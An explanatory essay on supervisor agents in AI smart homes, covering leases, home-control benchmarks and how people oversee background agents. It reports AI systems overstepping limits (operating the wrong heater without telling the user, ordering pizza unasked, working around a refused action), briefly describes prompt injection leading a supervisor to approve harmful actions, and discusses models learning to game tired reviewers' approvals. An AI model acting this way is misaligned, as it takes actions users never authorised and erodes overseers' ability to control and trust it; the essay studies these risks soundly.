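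All the results come from one testbed with four agents and about ten devices. Zhan and colleagues assumed that agents might crash but that nobody had tampered with them. A lease shows only that the supervisor approved a command. If someone planted a misleading instruction in a message the supervisor reads, the supervisor might issue a valid lease for a harmful action.

### A guess recorded as a request

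In the demonstration's conflict scene, the supervisor put the user's request above the evening routine, which would have dimmed the lights. Zhan and colleagues describe the settings it protected as "bright lighting that the user explicitly requested".

The user had written only "I'm working from home today." The system set the lighting on its own, to a level below 60%, which isn't obviously bright.

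Somebody had presumably set up the evening routine that dims the lights to 20%, and that was the only instruction anyone had given about the lights. In effect, the supervisor's guess overrode it because the guess was treated as a request. The decision may still have been right. Someone who tells a home-control system that he is working presumably wants it to do something, and few people want to work at 20% brightness. He could also read the supervisor's reasoning in the group chat and object.

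This kind of error can spread in HearthNet because the agents treat the shared record as the truth and reload it before acting. If the record contains an entry that the user requested this lighting, every later decision starts from that entry. C@sa treated the resident's wishes as uncertain. It used its 80% estimate in each calculation and could lower it when new readings came in, whereas "the user requested it" has no probability attached. The entry also misplaces responsibility, because anyone reading the log after a complaint would conclude that the resident had chosen the settings himself.

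Mistakes matter more when the system can spend money. Ferilli and colleagues illustrate their butler with a scenario in which the system infers, one Friday evening, that a resident called Steve wants to relax at home. It rules out football because his girlfriend is there and her profile shows that she doesn't like it. It predicts that he will have pizza and beer, so it starts cooling a beer, finds no pizza in the house and orders one, all without Steve asking. Cooling a beer he doesn't drink costs almost nothing, but he has to pay for the pizza, and he would have trouble disputing the charge if the log recorded it as his order.

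The simplest remedy is to store what the person said separately from what the system inferred, and to give the inference less weight when the two conflict. The supervisor could also ask. *A Vision for Room-scale AI Interaction* (Oechsner, Leusmann et al., 2025) distinguishes between a room that acts without being prompted, such as by turning down the heat under a pot about to boil over, and one that asks the user first. The pot leaves little time for a question, but asking about the lights would have taken the user a few seconds and replaced a guess with his stated preference.

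### The tenant's heating, stage by stage

The conflict in the tenant's flat begins with an event, a jump in the price of power, rather than a message. The energy agent loads the latest record, which includes the daughter's standing rule about saving energy, and proposes 18°C until eight.

The supervisor will detect a conflict only if the tenant's health rules are in the shared record. If the rules are only in the medication agent's instructions, the energy agent's proposal looks harmless, and the flat cools before any agent compares the two goals. If the rules are in the record, the medication agent proposes keeping the flat at 21°C.

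At the "verify and grant" step, both proposals pass the check for the latest record. If the policy lets agents set the heating anywhere between 17°C and 22°C, they pass the policy check too. The supervisor's language model has to decide the rest, and how much it has to guess depends on how the health rule is worded. If the rule is "at least 20°C", the model can reject 18°C by simple arithmetic, but with "keep her warm" it has to judge whether 18°C is warm enough for an 81-year-old whose medical history it may not have.

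Suppose the supervisor compromises on 20°C. It issues the energy agent a lease for the radiators, limited to that temperature and expiring at eight. The lease lists the price and the health rule as reasons. The adapter checks the lease and lowers the heating, and the recording agent logs the change.

At half past six, the daughter adds a note that her mother has a chest infection. That makes the lease stale, so the energy agent can't use it again. But the radiators stay at 20°C, because cancelling permission for new commands doesn't undo an old one. The lease's expiry at eight doesn't reset them either. Another agent has to propose 21°C and obtain its own lease, and if the supervisor is down by then, the flat stays cooler than anyone intended.

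The supervisor could also misinterpret the daughter's words, as with the working-from-home message. If she once typed "Mum's bills are frightening" and the supervisor recorded that as a request for lower temperatures, the energy agent would have the support of a request nobody had made every cold evening. Whether the daughter's wishes should outweigh her mother's is a separate question.

Rangila and colleagues, who tested their design with simulated devices, would send the same conflict through a series of fallbacks. Their safety agent always wins, but it deals with fire, gas and smoke. Otherwise a language model decides. If that fails, the system gives each agent a score:

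score = 0.6 × a × (1 − 0.5c) + 0.4 × p

Here *a* is the agent's past acceptance rate, *c* is its rate of conflict with other agents, and *p* is its fixed priority, which is 0.9 for health and 0.6 for energy. If the energy agent has an acceptance rate of 95% and a conflict rate of 10%, while the health agent has 60% and 40%, energy scores 0.78 and health 0.65, so the flat cools. If the scoring fails as well, the system uses priority alone, so the health agent wins and the flat stays warm.

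The outcome could also depend on whether the system classifies her warmth as comfort. If it does, the climate agent requests it with a priority of 0.5, and energy takes precedence under that last fallback. A resident can change this with a slider, but by the published values, the slider has to move three-quarters of the way towards comfort before comfort and energy have equal priority.

### Other ways to arrange the agents

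A home can use fixed rules instead of a supervisor, each with a trigger, an optional condition, and an action. One rule in the tenant's flat might set the heating to 18°C when power is expensive, and another might set it to 21°C when she is due her medication. If both fire together, nobody can predict the heating's final setting. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) calls this an "actuator race".

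Rules can also clash without naming the same device. *SHACR* gives the example of a flat with a cleaning schedule for the robot vacuum, a rule that registers someone as present when the hall sensor detects movement, and a rule that unlocks the front door in the daytime when someone is present. If the vacuum crosses the hall during the day while nobody is home, the door unlocks. Each rule makes sense by itself, and reading them won't reveal the link between them because it is physical.

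Fixed rules do let engineers look for such combinations before anyone moves in. *SHACR* does this with a map of how each device affects its surroundings, including that a moving vacuum sets off a motion sensor. A supervisor that improvises has no complete list of rules to check in advance. It would probably need the same kind of map, since a language model made over a third fewer errors classifying such conflicts when given one.

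Another option is a single agent with many tools. In *SAGE*, Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues (2023) gave one model tools to look things up, question the user and operate every device. In the tenant's flat, such an agent would weigh the price of power and the health rules together, with no worker agents that could hold back a relevant fact. The drawback is that it would control everything from the radiators to the front door.

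Zhan and colleagues prefer a few long-lived specialist agents because they find them easier to audit and restart. They also argue that a single central agent couldn't replace these specialists, since the phone has apps and sensors that the other computers can't reach. This argument isn't entirely convincing, because a simple program on the phone could pass camera images and screen taps to a central agent. Leases don't require several agents either, since adapters could check that a single agent holds a lease, provided that separate software issued it.

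Agents could also negotiate as equals, and Kephart and Chess describe several ways to do this. In the simplest, an agent serves whoever asks first until it runs out of capacity. In another, it sets a price in real or artificial currency, which other agents accept or refuse. More elaborate bargaining involves several rounds of offers and may include an arbiter, whose role begins to resemble a supervisor's. If the tenant's agents traded this way, the medication agent could buy three hours of heating from the energy agent. However, someone would have to decide how much currency each agent gets, and that decision would largely determine how warm the tenant is.

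Negotiation can also be unstable, because each agent's adjustments change the conditions the others were adjusting to. Kephart and Chess report that researchers had already observed this kind of instability. In a home, the energy agent might raise its price each time the medication agent bid more, causing the heating to go up and down.

Many homes end up with the last arrangement, in which assistants from several companies don't work together. Carneiro, Águia and colleagues, in *Coordinating Multi-Assistant Interaction in Smart Homes* (2026), note that assistants such as Alexa and Siri stay within their makers' own systems, and that competing wake words can lead to misrecognition. They built a front end, the Butler Assistant, that scores how well a request fits each of its home-control, kitchen and weather assistants, then passes it to one of them. If the top two scores are within 0.08 of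 each other, it tries to choose from context or asks the user which assistant they meant.

The Butler Assistant saves people from remembering which assistant does what, but it handles only requests. The assistants in the study were specialised and worked through a shared routing system, which a rival company would have to agree to join. Even if it did, one company's energy agent and another's health agent could both respond to the price jump at five o'clock without going through the Butler Assistant, because nobody would have made a request.

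## How reliable are these systems, and does a supervisor help?

HearthNet's supervisor resolved every conflict it encountered, but there were only five. Benchmarks give better evidence because researchers test many models on the same hundreds of tasks. Three recent benchmarks test a single language model agent that responds to requests in a simulated home, so they measure how well a model can run a home but not whether a supervisor would improve on that. The evidence on supervisors comes from other kinds of work, such as financial analysis and programming.

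### Running a simulated home

*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simulator whose devices follow Matter, the industry standard for how smart home products communicate. Simulated time advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so a room cools gradually after an agent turns on the air conditioning. The benchmark has 600 requests of six kinds. Half of them are impossible because the room lacks the device, the device is already at full power, or the requested times contradict each other. An agent passes an impossible task only if it finds the obstacle and explains it to the user.

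GPT-5.1 did best of the 18 models. The table shows its success rates next to those of GPT-4.1, the strongest model that doesn't reason at length before acting.

| Example of the request | GPT-4.1, possible | GPT-4.1, impossible | GPT-5.1, possible | GPT-5.1, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How humid is the kitchen? | 98% | 82% | 100% | 94% |
| It feels sticky in here | 44% | 44% | 80% | 50% |
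| Set the air purifier's fan to 100% | 84% | 88% | 86% | 92% |
| Turn off the lights in ten minutes | 50% | 12% | 60% | 100% |
| Turn off the lights when the dishwasher finishes | 46% | 34% | 72% | 92% |
| Make the dishwasher and washer finish together | 34% | 32% | 56% | 44% |

GPT-5.1 succeeded on 77% of the 600 tasks and GPT-4.1 on 54%. A typical model did much worse, with a median of 51% on feasible commands that named a device and a setting, and 13% on feasible timed requests, such as turning off the lights in ten minutes. None of the four models small enough to run on a modest home computer exceeded 4% on any kind of timed request.

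GPT-4.1 often detected that a device was missing but did something else. When a user asked it to warm a kitchen that had no heat pump, it operated the one in the living room instead of telling the user. It usually missed the contradiction when a request specified impossible times. GPT-5.1 detected every contradiction in the simplest timed requests, but fewer than half in those that required two machines to finish at the same time.

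Timed actions matter more for background AI than for a voice assistant because much of a background agent's work is scheduled for later. Seo and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to missing feedback. When an agent sends a device an invalid command, it gets an error message and can try again. More than 40% of the successes with direct commands included such a recovery. But when an agent schedules a command, the system confirms only that the command is on the schedule. If the tenant's energy agent lowers her heating at five and schedules a faulty command to restore it at eight, the agent gets no error message at either time.

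Asking GPT-4.1 to check its own work barely helped. It recovered from at most 18.5% of its errors on requests tied to another device finishing, and from none on requests that needed two machines to finish at the same time. When the simulator immediately reported that scheduled commands had failed, the model recovered from 55–67% of its errors. Seo and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, because no real home has a perfect detector of failed commands.

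GPT-5.1 scored better but averaged more than 100 seconds on several kinds of task. By comparison, the agents in Rangila's design run every 20 seconds.

### Bigger homes and people who point

*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, has 1,100 tasks in homes ranging from small flats to a house with 135 devices. An agent fails a task if it changes a device that the request didn't concern. When models had to look up the state of the home themselves, the best of the 13, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 85% of the time, and the median was 76%. Automations, such as turning on the hall lights whenever a sensor detects movement, were again the weak point. The median success rate on them was 49%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 64%. None of the benchmark's seven categories is devoted to impossible requests.

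Scores fell as homes became more complex. Given a full summary of the home, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95% in the simplest homes and 84% in the most complex, while Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, dropped from 73% to 47%. This is a reasonable argument for worker agents, because a heating agent that sees only six radiators has fewer devices to mix up, whatever the size of the building.

People at home don't always name the device they mean. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,632 recorded or synthesised spoken requests, together with pictures and sound from the room. Users point at a lamp, complain about "that humming noise" or mention "my room". Gemini 3.1 Pro was again the best of 16 models, scoring 73%, compared with 82% for people doing the same tasks. The median model scored about 37%. These scores combine immediate and timed requests, and about 29% of the tasks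 are impossible.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about a point of humans when users named the device, but it scored 57% to humans' 80% when the request depended on who was speaking, as in "my room". Several models that failed on these requests hadn't looked up who was speaking, and some then chose a device in the room the person was in. If a guest in the kitchen asked for the heater in her room to be turned off, such a model might turn off the kitchen heater instead.

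Newer models have superseded most of those in the three benchmarks. OpenAI followed GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.4 and then, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has released Claude Sonnet 5.5 since *SMH-Bench* tested Sonnet 4.6, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, initially with restricted access, at the end of September. The newest models would probably score higher, just as GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-4.1. But an operator whose system makes thousands of decisions a day has good reason to pick a cheap, fast model, so the median scores may be a better guide than the top scores to how these systems perform in an ordinary home.

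### The arithmetic of a supervisor

Suppose an evening's work in the tenant's flat takes 20 steps, each depending on the one before, and the agents get each step right 98% of the time. The chance that all 20 go right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%.

Now add a supervisor that corrects half the errors. Each step fails 1% of the time instead of 2%, and the chance rises to

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

The supervisor also interprets the original request and passes it on to the workers. If it misreads the request 5% of the time, the workers may carry out the wrong plan perfectly, so the chance of a good evening is

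0.95 × 0.82 ≈ 78%.

A misreading rate of about 18% cancels the gain, because 0.82 × 0.82 is about 67% again. Since a single agent can also misread a request, the 5% covers only the extra misreadings that a supervisor introduces, for example by leaving out an important instruction when it summarises what the daughter asked for.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a similar formula for teams of agents. It makes the same assumption and also assumes that the supervisor catches a constant share of errors.

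Errors are not independent when one supervisor is shared, because a single wrong entry in its record can affect every step. Clustered errors do not always reduce the number of good evenings. A supervisor that corrected every error on half the evenings and none on the rest would give 83% good evenings, slightly more than before. But all the failures would fall on the evenings when its record was wrong, and a household whose record stayed wrong would get no help from the supervisor.

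Running the supervisor and the workers on the same model does more damage, because they tend to misunderstand the same things and the supervisor approves mistakes it would have made itself. Assuming that it corrects half the errors then looks optimistic. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own schedules, its best recovery rate was 18.5%. If we use that rate instead of 50%, all 20 steps succeed 72% of the time, and a 5% misreading rate lowers this to 68%, barely better than having no supervisor. The 18.5% figure comes from one older model on one kind of task, so the calculation only illustrates how much depends on the supervisor's ability to see errors that the workers missed.

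*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes errors that spread this way. In one case, agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later ones gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared.

A simple program could catch the energy agent's faulty schedule by comparing the bedroom's temperature with its target at half past eight. Because the thermometer reading doesn't depend on a language model, this check could work even if every agent in the flat mistakenly treated the heating as back on, but it would not catch a mistake in the target itself.

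### Teams compared with a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct comparison of designs. It tested a single agent and four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, design and type of task, with the same tools, instructions and computing budget for each design. In the central design, a supervisor runs the team. In the independent design, the agents never communicate, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.

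| Type of task | One agent's success rate | Relative change with central coordination | Relative change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Operating a computer by text commands | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

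Centrally coordinated agents beat independent agents on five of the six types of task, but they clearly beat a single agent on only one. A supervisor is therefore a fairly good remedy for the problems uncoordinated agents cause, but using a single agent is often cheaper. Agents that debated as equals did slightly better than centrally coordinated ones on the web and office tasks. Across all four kinds of team and all six types of task, the average change compared with a single agent was −0.3%.

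The records of individual runs explain much of the spread. To analyse a company, one agent can read its regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third studies its operations. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone and crafts the wall in three steps. The central design gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, though only the third agent's work was necessary. The messages between them used up computing that a single agent would have spent on the task.

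Only some household tasks divide well between agents. "Get the house ready for guests" splits naturally into heating, lights and music. But the tenant's trade-off between price and warmth is a single decision about one set of radiators, so dividing it between two agents creates a dispute that the supervisor has to settle.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tend to stop improving results once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The better home agents are already above that level for most requests, so if the pattern holds in homes, a supervisor would add little accuracy except perhaps on the hardest timed tasks. However, none of the six benchmarks involves a home, and the statistical model behind the threshold accounts for only about 37% of the variation in results. It was better at ranking designs, and correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the combinations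 held back for testing. The language models tested were from 2025 or earlier, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The same paper reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated ones 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computing that coordination failures cause. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* quotes the larger figures beside its formula for failed tasks, but they can't be the same quantity. The formula limits a team of *n* independent agents to *n* times one agent's failure rate, and Kim's teams had no more than four agents.

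### Mistakes at the top

*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models supervise other agents. More than 20 models directed the same seven worker agents, which ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, through 679 tasks such as analysing data and writing reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most tasks, 44%, while a typical model completed about a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest accuracy on individual steps, at 61%, but completed only 29% of the tasks.

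Models that reason at length did badly. GPT-5 completed 12% of the tasks. When the researchers turned its reasoning down, it used about 69% fewer tokens and its accuracy on individual steps rose from 25% to 30%. They think a supervisor's long reasoning crowds out the reports it has to read from all its workers. But in the simulated home, long reasoning helped a single agent handle timed requests on its own. An operator that chooses a supervisor based on single-agent test scores could therefore choose a poor one.

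Zhu and colleagues also examined failures by hand in four systems with GPT-4o as supervisor. They attributed 67.7% of the failures to the supervisor's planning or choice of worker, and the rest to the workers. This split probably overstates the supervisor's share. The supervisor often detected a worker's error and rearranged the task to compensate, which added to its own load, so some of the failures attributed to it began with a worker's error.

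In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues used seven systems and more than 200 tasks to sort failures by cause into 14 kinds in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 42% of failures to faults in how people specified the system, 37% to agents working at cross purposes and 21% to poor checking of results. A supervisor that only checked finished work more carefully would leave most of those causes in place.

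Cemri and colleagues studied systems that ran on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. They argued that better models alone would not be enough, because capable members can still fail in a badly organised team. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses this argument to support redundancy, in which several agents do the same step and the system looks for agreement. Redundancy helps catch occasional slips, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake.

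Later work suggests the shares would be different in a home. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) found that badly divided tasks caused 34% of the failures in one system and none in two others. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected problems from GitHub, where programmers publish and discuss code, and found that 63% were of types with no counterpart in Cemri's list.

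*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in each of Cemri's systems shared a supervisor and a workspace. Agents that serve different people and keep private information can fail in additional ways. If different companies supplied the tenant's agents, one agent might not know something about her that another did, and Cemri's figures would be little help in estimating how often that caused trouble.

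### When the supervisor is offline or wrong

A supervisor that must approve every action is a single point of failure, because everything that depends on it stops when it breaks down. If the computer it runs on works 99.5% of the time, the supervisor is down for about 44 hours a year. If it also needs an internet connection that is equally reliable and fails independently, it is down for about 87 hours a year.

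If the supervisor goes down at six in the evening, after lowering the tenant's heating, the worker agents can wait for it or act alone. If they wait, the flat stays cool, and if the fault lasts overnight, the door agent can't let the care worker in. If they act alone, the door opens, but the energy and medication agents may undo each other's changes to the heating all night.

The better choice depends on the device. The door agent could hold a standing permission to admit the care worker at her usual hours, which would keep working during a fault. But if the agency dismissed her that afternoon, an offline supervisor couldn't withdraw the permission. For heating, the worker agents could fall back on a temperature the daughter had chosen in advance, which needs no judgement from any model.

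A supervisor that makes wrong decisions is harder for software to detect than one that is offline, because it still replies promptly and issues valid permissions, and the workers carry out its decisions. Zhu and colleagues saw supervisors lose track of what their workers had already done, then repeat steps or stop too early. In the tenant's flat, a supervisor that stopped too early could lower the heating and never raise it again. Content from outside the home has also made home assistants act against their users' wishes.

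The damage also depends on how many homes share a supervisor's model and instructions. If 10,000 flats each had an independent 5% chance of a misreading on a given evening, about 500 would be affected that evening, and probably a different 500 the next. But if an update from the operator made the supervisor misread "keep her warm", every flat with that rule would go cold on the same night.

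## Can people oversee a system built to need little of their attention?

When a supervisor agent's mistake leaves a flat cold, the obvious safeguard is a person who notices and turns the heating back up. This requires someone to keep paying attention to the heating, which people buy a background system to avoid. They also have less reason to check the system the better it works.

### Bainbridge's ironies

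Engineers met this problem in factories and control rooms long before language models existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process to remove the operator's problems may instead add to them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when something goes wrong. Watching is exhausting, and taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises day to day. The operator therefore needs more training than someone who ran the plant by hand, to be ready for rare but crucial moments.

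Later researchers named two of the ways this goes wrong. One is the loss of situation awareness, which is a person's perception and understanding of what is happening around the system at a given moment. People who adjust a boiler by hand get this awareness from the work, but they tend to lose it when they only monitor the boiler. The other is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions and ignore evidence against them, even when the evidence is right.

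In the tenant's flat, the daughter lacks situation awareness if she hasn't looked at the temperature for a week. She shows automation bias if her mother says on the phone that she is cold and the daughter replies that the app shows the flat is comfortable. Sending the daughter more readings might fix the first problem but make the second one worse.

### Mistakes that look fine

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch an agent's mistakes when nothing draws attention to them. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each do six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a mistake that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, meaning a mistake that the check did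 not catch. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its work, but they often chose the wrong check. In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 cases, and in nine of those they misread it or failed to fix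 the problem.

People were briefly better at fixing silent defects after seeing the agent fail visibly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it may not hold up. If it does, it is a problem for background AI, which is usually right and so gives people long stretches in which to relax.

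The 39% depends heavily on which mistakes the researchers planted, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. Judging a heating change is also easier than judging code. But four of the six tasks contained a mistake, far more than anyone would tolerate from a home system. Another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), asked people to judge 18 actions, 7 of which were overreach. People who see errors that often have good reason to keep looking for them, so laboratory results probably overstate how well people would oversee a system that errs once in a hundred actions.

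In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried a clearer display as a remedy and got mixed results. They ran three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that operates a web browser. The original display listed the agent's steps at length, and people missed small but important errors. One participant had added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. They read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, though the cart held two.

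The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With 12 participants, a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected. Still, those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and presenting the process more neatly won't correct that.

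### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument starts from the limits of testing. Developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and testing long sequences costs more than most organisations can afford. Somebody therefore has to judge an agent's actions while it runs. This requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task. Long use of automated systems weakens all three, so overseers gradually lose the abilities they need.

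The argument depends on its last step, and the evidence for that step is of very uneven quality. Some of it consists of measurements of people who were not overseeing agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite a multicentre observational study of the risk that endoscopists lose skill after exposure to AI in colonoscopy. Because the study was observational, other changes at the same time could account for any loss of skill. They also cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but brain connectivity does not measure how well someone would catch an agent's mistake.

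The studies of agents show weak oversight at one point in time. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not follow the same people over months, so they could not measure whether oversight declined. Mitchell and colleagues also draw on a blog post in which a programmer calls the approval process "stultifying", an anonymous Reddit post about babysitting outputs, and a doctor's account of why he gave up AI scribes. These accounts show that some people experience the problem, but not how many.

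Their most worrying prediction is an extrapolation, a feedback loop they call "potential". AI companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. When a tired reviewer approves something quickly, the approval counts as a success in training, so the model could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next reviewer would then read even less carefully.

A home could develop a simpler version of this loop without retraining any model. In the smart home that Rangila and colleagues designed, an agent's score depends partly on its past acceptance rate. Suppose a system counts the daughter's approvals towards that rate, and she approves the energy agent's requests without reading them because she is tired. If the energy agent's acceptance rate rises from 70% to 75% and the other figures stay as in the earlier example, its score rises from 0.64 to 0.67. It would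 then start winning conflicts with the health agent, which scores 0.65.

Some of the results in *Looks Fine to Me* count against the claim of steady decline. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their earlier solutions had performed. People who regularly used agents did about as well as people who rarely did. This gives some support to critics who expect people to adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts. People also rarely learn afterwards which of a home system's decisions were wrong, and the participants improved only after receiving such feedback.

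Skill in the task did matter. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If people lose a skill by handing the work to an agent, they will probably catch fewer of its mistakes. There is fairly good evidence that people often oversee agents badly, but still little that overseeing agents makes them worse at it.

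### How professionals watch their agents

Software developers probably have the most practice at overseeing agents. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. Nearly all used agents several times a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and Passi is also one of the three people who made the argument that oversight degrades the overseer.

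They put a lot of effort in before the agent started, setting limits on what it could touch, working out a plan with it, and splitting large jobs into small ones that they could check separately. They rarely watched it run, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Some found that correcting it halfway through seldom worked, so they preferred to stop it and start again.

The developers did most of their checking afterwards and relied on shortcuts. They skimmed, treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and took passing tests as proof that the code was right. When the agent worked in an area they didn't know, they tended to trust it. One developer read every line of a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, thought the lines "looked legit", and shipped it. Another ran the same prompt through two agents and felt safer when they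 agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that people have to settle for good-enough checking because agents will always produce more than people can read, and they don't regard this as laziness. Interviews can't show how many errors got through, and 17 people, mostly at one company, can't represent a profession. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier not to watch them. But a background system in a home also does small tasks, and it always has more to do.

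The researchers expect other users to have a harder time than these developers, and there are several reasons to expect this in a household. A developer knows when the agent has finished, and has the code on screen with tests to run. The tenant's daughter has no test for whether 19°C is warm enough for her mother. She also has her own job, and may see the energy agent's request while she is on a train. Unlike the daughter, a developer may also have to answer for the work in meetings. One said they read every line of code because colleagues would ask about it there.

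Each decision in a home also looks trivial. In interviews before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people checked less when the stakes seemed low, and one participant in the experiment said the same. Keeping a home at 19°C for one evening is a low-stakes decision, but repeating it all winter might not be, and nobody is ever asked to approve the temperature for the whole winter.

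Households do have one advantage over the developer of a billing program, because they can feel when something is wrong. The tenant can feel that her bedroom is cold, but this doesn't help her because she can't change the flat's settings.

### Ten requests a day

An approval request is meant to make up for inattention by telling the account holder when to look. Suppose that the agents in the tenant's flat take 200 actions a day and that 2 of them are errors. The system sends the daughter 10 approval requests, 1 of which concerns an error, and she catches such an error 60% of the time. The number of errors that pass unnoticed each day is then

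2 − (1 × 0.6) = 1.4,

or about ten a week. Many would be harmless, such as a light that goes off five minutes late. Nine of the ten requests were needless, and every needless request teaches her that she can approve without reading.

The system could send her more requests, so that more errors reach her, or fewer, so that she reads each one more carefully. The table is based on the assumption that she catches a smaller share of the errors when she gets more requests. All the figures are invented.

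| Requests a day | Errors among them | Needless requests | Share of those errors she catches | Errors that pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | none | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 80% | 80% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 60% | 1.4 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 96% | 30% | 1.5 |
| 200 | 2 | 99% | 10% | 1.8 |

On these assumptions, 3 requests a day protect the tenant as well as 40. If each takes 20 seconds, 3 requests take one minute of the daughter's day and 40 take about 13. Asking about everything would take over an hour and catch very little. Asking more often would catch more errors if her attention held up better. With 40 requests a day, she would have to catch more than 37.5% of the 1.6 errors among them to improve on the 0.6 she catches with 3 requests.

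She would also refuse some good actions. If the system asked about all 200 and she refused 2% of the good ones, she would block about four a day, twice the number of errors.

Even if the daughter caught every error the system flagged, with 10 requests a day, one error would still get through because no request covered it. Errors that no request covers may well be the worst ones, because a supervisor that has misread a rule has no reason to flag the result.

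Many people clearly stop reading approval prompts, though it is hard to say how quickly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files. Users' review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of them, and 80 of those involved automatic approval. Some users had switched off the prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. Because the paper covers only reports of problems, it doesn't show how common automatic approval is among people who haven't had any.

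In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed the user a command but not what it would do to the files. "Set zone 2 to 18.0 until 20:00?" has the same fault, since it doesn't show the daughter that her mother is sitting in zone 2. A request to approve a single action can also hide the combined effect of a series. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) uses for comparison a conventional approval screen that shows people neither the agent's earlier actions nor their combined consequence. Six cuts of half a degree would each look harmless on such a screen, but together they would lower the flat's temperature from 21°C to 18°C.

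Companies may misread the approvals too. Anthropic interpreted experienced users' greater reliance on automatic approval mainly as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. Refusing isn't always effective either. One person in that study refused several requests, saw the agent carry on another way, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Similarly, if the daughter refuses to set the radiators to 18°C and the energy agent then proposes less hot water, her mother may still end up less comfortable.

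### Lifts, thermostats and autopilots

None of this would matter much if background AI were as dependable as a lift. People use lifts every day without checking the cable, and leave a thermostat alone for years. Watching more closely would gain them nothing and leave them less attention for things that need it. Anyone who objects to AI running unwatched has to explain why it is fine for lifts to do so.

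Engineers can write down a lift's limits. It moves between floors and opens its doors, and a separate mechanism can stop it from moving while they are open. Inspectors can test it, and it is still the same machine a month after it passes. When it fails, it usually stops, and everyone inside knows. Passengers can ignore it partly because a maintenance company is paid to look after it.

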